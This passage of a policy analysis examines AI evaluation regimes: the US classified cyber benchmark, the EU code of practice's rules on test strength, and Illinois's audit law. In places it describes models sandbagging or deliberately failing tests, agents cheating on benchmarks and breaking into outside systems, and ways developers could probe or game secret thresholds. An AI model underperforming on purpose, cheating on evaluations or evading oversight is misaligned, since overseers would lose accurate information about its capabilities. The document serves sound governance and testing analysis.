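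The quick review needs care because the EU compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time. The guidelines say this level will rise as models improve. That keeps the list short, but a model doesn't become harmless when better ones appear. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that run on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. By the time a model's abilities are common enough for it to drop off the list, many more people have access to them.

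### What a threshold can settle

A compute threshold can determine which developers have to report to the government and, in the EU, which have to evaluate their models and open them to inspection. Thresholds are useful mostly for closed models, since CAISI and UK AISI can download an open-weight model regardless of its training compute. They are most useful for unreleased models, because people outside the company might not know these models exist.

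Even then, a law can miss models if it defines them too narrowly. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so OpenAI's internal prototype, the one behind the attack on Hugging Face, seems to fall outside it, however much computation it took. New York's definition depends on training rather than release. From January, large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. That duty covers a prototype like OpenAI's if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

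A tester can't determine how dangerous a model is, or how strong an adversary to assume, from the number of operations used to train it. Suppose one developer publishes the parameters of a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and another keeps a model trained with 10²⁷ behind filters and monitors its customers' accounts. An attacker could spend a million dollars retraining the smaller model in private, but might only be able to send prompts to the larger one. The smaller model could easily need the more demanding test.

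## The classified US cyber benchmark: secrecy and a government tester

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs US agencies to measure how well AI models can hack, using a classified test. It selects models by their capabilities instead of their training compute. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training models on its tasks, so secrecy seems like a simple answer to adaptation, but it also leaves very few people outside the government able to judge the test's quality.

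### What the order provides

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave three agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. They are the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend military networks. The process must also set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult several other officials. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether each model meets it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) takes the phrase to include the decision about each model.

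Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

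The label itself isn't voluntary. Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not hear the result, since the agencies share assessments only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). But the NSA needs a developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release, so a developer that declines can probably avoid the label until its model is on sale.

### From June to December 2026

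A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the voluntary framework on time but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials presented it to invited companies, and Emily Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Its contents are known only through unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that the companies could not photograph or scan the document and were relying on memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as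 "you know what I mean". The companies were also still unsure who would review their models.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

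CAISI also became less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. An Associated Press article of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt can't have been complete. NIST still lists the July assessment of GLM-5.2, findings on two other Chinese open-weight models followed, and the centre published its draft guidance on measuring uplift in late November. The halt seems limited to results on American closed models, the kind the framework covers.

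In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Bessent's department is helping to build the benchmark. By November the White House had formally established the force and CAISI had its new name, which uses the president's preferred term for AI, but neither change altered the text of the order.

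### What secrecy protects

Public cyber tests quickly lose their usefulness. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security firm Armadin says its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. The agents may have become better at hacking in general, or only at those particular tests. A tester can find out which by checking whether the improvement carries over to private tasks.

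Developers usually want high scores, but they may prefer a low score on this benchmark because developers of covered models are asked to wait up to 30 days. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping most of its hacking skill. Keeping the tasks secret makes that much harder. It also prevents agents from looking up the answers, as they have done on public benchmarks. But it doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested and doing badly on purpose.

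Secrecy also keeps information from attackers. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Merve Hickok (2026) criticizes the order but accepts that a classified benchmark prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Some realistic tasks might also rely on unpatched software flaws, and publishing those tasks would reveal the flaws to criminals.

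Classifying the tasks does not by itself hide them from the developer. A closed model normally runs on the developer's servers, so a tester who sends it a task also sends the task to the developer. The government can avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but then it has to hold the parameters of several of the world's most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

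### Errors that outsiders cannot find

ExploitGym contained impossible tasks even though its developers had published it. A secret benchmark can have the same fault, and far fewer people can notice it. Suppose the threshold is 60 tasks out of 100, and 20 are broken. A model that can solve 70% of the sound tasks scores 0.7 × 80 = 56 and doesn't get the label. Cheating has the opposite effect, since a model that finds a loophole may reach the threshold without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

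Outsiders also need to know how hard the testers tried. UK AISI's cyber tests showed that a model can complete much longer tasks with a larger token budget, so the same model could fall below the American threshold with a small budget and above it with a large one. Unless the budget is disclosed, outsiders can't tell whether "not covered" means that the model is safe in the hands of a hobbyist or of a foreign intelligence service.

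Hickok compares the benchmark with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish criteria and keep records that courts and experts can later examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. A yearly count of the models tested, the models labelled and the developers who declined would at least show whether anybody was using the programme, without revealing anything about the tasks.

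Secrecy about the framework is harder to defend than secrecy about the benchmark. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmark, and quotes an unnamed White House official who accepted that unclassified documents exist but saw no need to "broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy is a party to the lawsuit, but the text of the order supports its reading. Knowing how the government chooses trusted partners, or which office receives a model, would not help a developer train for the benchmark.

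### What repeated results give away

A developer can learn about a secret test from its models' scores. Suppose it submits a model and then a version that has lost the ability to attack web browsers. If the score falls from 62 to 50, at least about 12 of the 100 tasks probably involve browsers. A few more comparisons like this would reveal much of what the test covers, though not the tasks themselves.

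The government could report only whether a model is covered, but a developer could still find the threshold through repeated tests. If the developer can weaken its model in 100 small steps, seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find the step at which the model is no longer covered, because seven answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. This would be harmless if the developer then released the weakened model, but it would defeat the test if the developer released the stronger one.

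A developer that can keep submitting models is also more likely to get a favourable score by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it has about a 14% chance of scoring below 45. If a developer submits 20 versions of equal ability and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores below 45 is 1 − 0.86²⁰, or about 95%.

These risks apply to the American benchmark because the order invites developers to ask about models still under development. The published text sets no limit on how often they may ask. The agencies could cap the number of submissions, withhold scores, and run a final test on the exact version the developer will release. Axios reported in August that officials had already encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

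### Tests that are partly open

One compromise is to publish the method and keep the tasks private. The agencies would state which skills they test, how they score them, what token budget they allow and how many successes put a model above the threshold. The EPA's extra emissions tests worked similarly, with public limits and unannounced conditions. In July, NIST also introduced a programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Publishing the method would let experts criticise an unrealistic budget or a badly chosen threshold, though they still couldn't spot a broken task. Attackers would learn which skills the government measures, but the main types of cyberattack are already well known.

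Rotating the tasks limits what developers can learn from repeated results. If the agencies replaced a quarter of the tasks every three months, no task would stay in use for more than a year. Each edition would still share three quarters of its tasks with the one before, so the agencies could use those to compare old and new models. But they would have to keep writing and checking new tasks.

The agencies could also release retired tasks once software makers have fixed any flaws involved. Outsiders could then look for errors and rescore earlier models. Their corrections would come too late for a developer whose model had already received the wrong label, but testers who expect an outside check have a reason to be careful. Tasks based on intelligence about foreign attackers might have to stay secret for much longer.

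These measures can be used together. The strongest case for secrecy applies to tasks that are still in use or that reveal intelligence sources, not to the token budget or the scoring rules.

### The NSA's knowledge and its other missions

The NSA sees how foreign governments break into networks, so it can build tasks from real operations that a private tester would never hear about. Senator Ted Budd (2026) called the agency's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" in a letter of 26 June to two White House officials. The NSA also takes no fees from developers, whereas a private auditor may worry about losing a client.

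But the NSA also wants to use the models it evaluates. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that it wanted access to "all the models". Defense One cites New York Times reporting that the agency was experimenting with a version of Claude Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. In a June memorandum, the president directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

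These missions could distort the test. When a model is labeled covered, its developer is invited to give the government up to 30 days of early access, so an agency that wants that access has a reason to set the threshold low. An agency that finds a useful software flaw while testing a model may prefer to exploit it rather than report it. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either, but because the benchmark is classified, there probably wouldn't be any even if it had.

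The NSA also belongs to the Defense Department, which has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax some limits on military use of its models, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of that action. Even a fair assessment of Anthropic's next model might therefore look like retaliation, and the company couldn't check it.

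### CAISI's agreements and budget

CAISI is the obvious alternative, because its mandate covers unclassified tests and it already has agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, those agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had renegotiated the older ones (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). Access after release is an advantage over the order's 30 days, because testers can test a model again when attackers find a new method.

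CAISI has its own conflict of interest. Part of its mandate is to serve as industry's main point of contact for testing and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. It also compares American models with Chinese ones. A harsh report on an American model could make its other work harder. Still, CAISI doesn't conduct hacking operations, so it has no reason of its own to keep a software flaw secret.

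The centre's larger problem is money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts the centre's funding at about $15 million by including part of a government loan. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year, and that doing everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it would take up to $84 million.

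| Work | IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI, per year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and coordinating with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Computing, contracts, support staff and other costs | About $32 million |

IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $13.7 million would pay for at most 39 people to follow the whole field and test every important model. The full estimate may be too low, because IFP expects a test to run for many years before it needs a major update. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Axios quotes, found that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". If this is true of cyber tests, the government will have to keep paying to develop new ones.

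CAISI's current budget would not pay for much testing against a serious adversary. The computation for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident would have cost about 4% of CAISI's yearly appropriation. Retraining four open-weight models a year at a million dollars each would cost another 40%. The president's 2027 budget request would raise CAISI's funding to $27 million, slightly above IFP's minimal version. The order provides no new money to the NSA or anyone else.

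### Political control

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In May the Commerce Department also removed the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

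Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please technology companies. Others expect working closer to the president to bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for losing the freedom to report bad news.

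A law establishing CAISI would give it some protection. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced such a bill in June. Budd's letter asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish as much of its research as possible. That seems better than choosing one of them. The NSA could supply tasks drawn from secret intelligence, while CAISI wrote the public method and published whatever results it safely could. The president's appointees would still control both agencies, so the arrangement would do little to prevent political interference.

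### How voluntary the access is

A developer that expects to do badly can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap in coverage, along with a narrow definition of covered models and a review period too short to find the risks. Thirty days is enough for UK AISI's opening week or two of automated tests and some expert work, but it leaves little time to fix a weakness and retest the model.

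The framework also leaves out open-weight models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says it was never "the right tool" for Chinese ones, since their developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That doesn't explain why it excludes American ones. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them afterward. Officials told companies in August that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026).

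The government has other ways to put pressure on a developer. When it restricted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's brief. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of its new models at the government's request, without any public order. After these two cases, a large American company may see the 30-day review as the safer choice. This pressure could bring more models into the review than a purely voluntary programme would, but the government has not told developers what they must do to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received.

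### Research centres as outside assessors

On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a check on the NSA that would leave the benchmark classified. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. In the federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These organisations do research for the government under long-term agreements. Liu names MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

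The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also proposes that NIST publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners, which it could do without revealing any tasks.

Liu acknowledges that an extra assessor adds time and cost, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. Those contracts address the objection about facilities better than the one about delay. If an assessor took ten of the 30 days, the NSA would have a third less time for its own tests unless the two worked in parallel. The centres would also need enough staff who understand frontier models, whom developers also want to hire.

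Another problem is that the centres, though independent of developers, rely on federal money and already work with the agencies whose decisions they would check. A centre might therefore hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. The agencies could reduce both problems by having two centres separately examine each edition of the benchmark before any developer submits a model. The centres could confirm that every task has a solution, look for loopholes, and run the test on models that are already public. This would not extend the 30 days, and the NSA would have to explain any disagreement between the two centres.

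## The EU code of practice: writing test strength into a standard

The EU publishes its rules on testing and leaves most of the testing to developers, which is almost the reverse of the American arrangement. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk (usually one above the 10²⁵ compute threshold) must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking the model to find its weaknesses. The Act doesn't specify how skilled or persistent the attackers should be. A code of practice from July 2025 specifies some of this but leaves much of it to the developer.

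### From the Act to the code

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission spent nine months on the code's safety and security chapter, according to their statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. Signing the code is voluntary. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may use other means to show that they comply with the Act. If a developer signs, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the developer follows the code.

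In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) warn that following the chapter is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that skips a test therefore commits no separate offence, but gives the Commission good evidence that it broke Article 55.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list, nor were DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, three Chinese developers of leading open-weight models, which adversaries can alter most freely. The AI Act still applies to these four companies if they offer a covered model in the EU, but the Commission would have to judge their tests without a standard they had agreed to.

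### The AI Office's powers and first cases

The AI Office has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, demand access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The office prefers to start with informal compliance talks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

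The European Commission's formal powers to test models are very strong. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand a model's parameters and any access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's queries. This would keep the test tasks hidden from the developer, whereas classifying the American benchmark does not by itself hide its tasks from developers. Unless the Commission runs the model itself, it still has to trust the developer to switch the logs off. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

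The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received the requests, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

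The EU AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

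On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg had reported that formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines may take much longer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in those early cases during the first year.

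### How strong the code says a test must be

The central rule requires a developer, at a minimum, to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art techniques and to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in its own risk scenarios. Its tests must also match the tools and software the model will have in ordinary use, and minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. A developer would fail this rule if its scenario described a criminal group that retrains models but its testers only wrote prompts. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is roughly what the rule requires for an open-weight model, and a test of the released version alone would fall short.

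The developer writes the scenarios, so it has an incentive to imagine a weak adversary. The code limits this a little by defining the cyber and weapons risks to include both lower barriers for novices and greater harm from any attack. A developer that considered only novices would ignore half of the definition.

The code requires developers to give testing teams enough time, for example at least 20 business days in most cases. This is close to the American order's 30 calendar days, or about 21 business days. A developer that allowed only five would not automatically fail, but it would have to explain why five were enough. The teams also need sufficient computation and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The developer must give them, as appropriate, the model's written reasoning, its internal signals, and a version with the fewest safeguards. This covers much of the access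 that Apollo Research has asked for, although "as appropriate" leaves the developer room to refuse.

Tests of safeguards have to include "adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". The more a developer relies on its safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. A developer can test its filters lightly if it argues that its model is too weak to help with an attack, but not if it accepts that the model is dangerous and argues that the filters make it safe to release.

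The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares developers' published reports with the elicitation rule. It lists practices such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and scores for five attempts per question. Both improve on a single fixed run, but neither shows that the testers matched a particular adversary.

### Outside evaluators and the two exceptions

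Developers must also have independent outside evaluators assess each systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, for instance after keeping a public call open for 20 business days. Opening the call a week before release would be too late. A developer using this exception must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

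The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. Whether a model undergoes adaptive testing therefore depends on its results on a fixed test. A model that underperforms on the benchmarks, deliberately or because of its training, could escape outside testing.

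The developer may also ignore minor increases in ability. A model that qualifies this way can apparently serve as the reference for the next one, once the developer has done its own assessment and sent the AI Office a report. Small increases could then add up over several releases without an outside test, much as they could under OpenAI's method for open-weight releases.

### Reports and monitoring after release

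By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report on how it tested the model and why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can check these samples for cheating, but five may be too few to find it. If an agent cheated in 10% of its runs, the probability that five random runs would include at least one with cheating is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The office would need 29 runs for a 95% chance. It can demand more samples, and probably always should for agent tests.

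After release, the developer has to monitor how people use the model and give some outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. These rules help prevent the developer from tailoring the model to their tests or suppressing their findings.

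A developer must update its report when something materially undermines its case for safety, such as a near miss, a new tool for the model or a better evaluation method. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed. This exception works poorly when adversaries adapt, because an unchanged model becomes easier to misuse whenever attackers find a better method. The general duty to update would still apply, but only if the developer noticed the new method and accepted that it mattered.

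### One requirement as a test specification

A testing team needs more detail than the words "adversarial pressure" to start work, so the table turns the rule into a test of a closed model's safeguards against cyber misuse. The figures in the middle column are illustrative.

| Element | Example specification | What the code fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group without state support | The developer chooses, within the code's description of the risk |
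| Skill | Three experienced red-teamers with an automated attack program | Skill must match the relevant misuser; the code suggests qualifications for testers |
| Budget | 20 business days and €100,000 of computation | 20 days as an example; computation must be "adequate" |
| Access | Ordinary customer accounts, plus a full description of the safeguards | Kinds of access, to be given as appropriate |
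| Tries | Unlimited within the budget, with a new account after each ban | No number |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the first jailbreak that works on 75% of unseen requests, or when the budget runs out | No rule |
| Re-testing | After any change to the safeguards, within 30 days of a new published attack, and every six months | Before a deliberate material change goes on sale; otherwise within a "reasonable" time, with a six-monthly update that has exceptions |

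FAR.AI's minimal standard uses the same 75% mark. The stopping rule matters because a developer that can end the test at any time can stop while the result still looks good. A fixed end point also makes an unsuccessful search easier to interpret. Three people working eight hours a day for 20 days put in 480 hours. If they find no jailbreaks, and jailbreaks turn up at a constant average rate, the result supports a claim that a similar team would need at least 480/3 = 160 hours on average to find one.

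The code specifies a much stronger adversary, but only for theft of a model's parameters. Developers must protect them against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. If "several months" means three and each person works 160 hours a month, the group has 10 × 3 × 160 = 4,800 hours. At one jailbreak per 160 hours, a rate the failed search does not rule out, the group would find about 30 jailbreaks.

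Supporting a claim that the average is at least 4,800 hours would take 14,400 hours of failed searching. At an assumed €100 an hour, this would cost €1.44 million, compared with €48,000 for the 480 hours. That is a lot for one test, but little for a company that spends billions on computation every quarter. The drafters specified a budget when they defined a thief, and they could have done the same for a misuser.

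### NIST, ISO and the International Network

Several other bodies publish guidance on testing, but none of it binds developers by itself. NIST's AI 800-1, a draft on managing misuse risk, recommends that developers identify who might misuse a model and how before they measure the risk. AI 800-2, the January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, does not rely on automated tests alone, and neither does the code. The code allows light automated checks during development but requires open-ended testing in the full assessment before release. NIST's November draft covers uplift studies, which the code mentions only as one possible method.

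ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A company can pay an outside firm to certify that it meets them, and a customer may require the certificate in a contract. But the standard doesn't set an attack budget, so a certified company could still have tested its model weakly.

A European standard could matter much more than the code. If the EU adopts a harmonised standard for the duties in Article 55, developers that meet it will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Following the code creates no such presumption, and the Act lets developers rely on the code only until such a standard exists. So far, the European standards bodies have worked mainly on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than on frontier models.

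The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testing bodies, including CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office. The practices it agreed in July 2026 may help members compare their results, but the network has no authority over developers. Many governments also have little capacity to use such guidance. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found most weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance than at setting up institutions.

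The code can give voluntary guidance some force. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods, so the AI Office could cite a NIST draft or the network's practices as evidence of what those methods were. When identifying risks, signatories must also take account of information from bodies the office endorses for that purpose, and the code gives the network, under its former name, as an example.

### Precise rules and general ones

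A rule that testers get 20 business days is easy to check, but a developer can satisfy it and still defeat its purpose by giving the testers an early version of the model or too few accounts. Volkswagen's cars similarly met emissions limits in the laboratory for years while exceeding them on the road. Precise numbers also become outdated, because automated tools get more done in 20 days than they used to, and a fixed token limit represents an attacker with a smaller budget every year. Setting the limit in euros would partly avoid this, because the same sum would buy more capable attacks each year.

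A general rule can keep up with new research without an amendment. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The code does not name adaptive attacks, but since Nasr and colleagues published their results in October 2025, a developer that tests its safeguards only against a fixed list of old jailbreaks has had a hard time arguing that it meets the rule.

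A breach would be hard to prove. The AI Office would have to show what the state of the art was on the day of the test and that the developer fell below it, and the developer could hire experts to disagree. The drafters deliberately used words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" throughout the evaluation rules. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, said not to expect any in the final version, and strengthened the reporting duties instead.

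Companies' own safety policies give some reason to worry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider could hardly tell whether a company had kept its commitments. The scores cover only what companies wrote, not what they did, and a standard borrowed from aviation and nuclear power is demanding for a young field. But a company that matched the best policy on each criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science can't fully explain the low scores.

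One compromise is to require precise reporting but keep the required test strength general. Before testing, each developer would write down the seven elements in the table, and afterwards it would report whether it kept to them. A developer can game a minimum of 20 days more easily than a duty to state how many days, tries and euros it used, since an honest answer would expose a weak test. The code already requires developers to describe how they ran each evaluation and what resources the testers had, so the AI Office could ask for most of these details now. It could then publish the typical figures without naming companies, and a developer far below them would be expected to explain why.

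Disclosure alone will not stop a developer that is content to report a weak test. The office would eventually need to set minimum numbers for test strength on the most serious risks, and to revise them regularly.

### Revising the numbers

The EU set a good precedent when it tightened its limits for road emissions tests in steps, but a bad one by not using its power to update the compute threshold. A power to revise is of little use if nobody has to exercise it, and Article 56 of the Act sets no fixed interval for reviewing the code. The AI Office is only required to encourage reviews "as appropriate".

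Reviewing a short annex every year would be easier than renegotiating the whole code. The annex could set the minimum hours, attempts and spending for each kind of adversary, while the general duty to use state-of-the-art methods stayed in force between reviews. Developers would know the minimum in advance but could not treat it as the limit of their obligations. The reviewers could use evidence from the previous year, such as how long UK AISI took to find a jailbreak or how much an open-weight model improved with retraining.

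Frequent revision may force developers to repeat expensive work, and it makes results from different years harder to compare. Every review is a chance to lobby for weaker rules, and a signatory that dislikes the new numbers can leave. The AI Office already chairs a taskforce of signatories that discusses how to apply the code, as the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* describes. Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The companies' practical knowledge is useful there, but if they also set the numbers, they will decide how hard testers may attack their products. Outside red-teamers have more reason than the companies to ask for a demanding test.

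Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. The code addresses this by requiring signatories to explain each change to their safety policies in a log. The AI Office could likewise publish its reasons whenever it lowers a minimum.

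## Independent audits: Illinois's law and an experiment in Gujarat

A developer that reports on its own tests has a reason to make them look strong. The EU code partly addresses this by requiring outside evaluators for many models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will also require a yearly audit of the developer itself from 2028, but it lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how badly this arrangement can work and how a regulator can improve it.

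### What Illinois requires

The duty applies to large frontier developers, which the Act defines by training compute and revenue, as California and New York do. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit rules don't provide for the state to license, approve or assign auditors.

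The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest.

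Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the developer can redact it on the same grounds, so the officials who enforce the law may never see the evidence behind a finding.

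Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that California and New York require large developers to assess and disclose their risks. Neither state requires developers to have those disclosures verified, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in either state's law.

### Whether the auditor has to test the model

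Under Illinois's law, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to write a safety framework, follow it and publish certain reports. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* makes the audit sound like a test of the models, but that section doesn't require the auditor to prompt a model. The duty to report safety incidents is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it.

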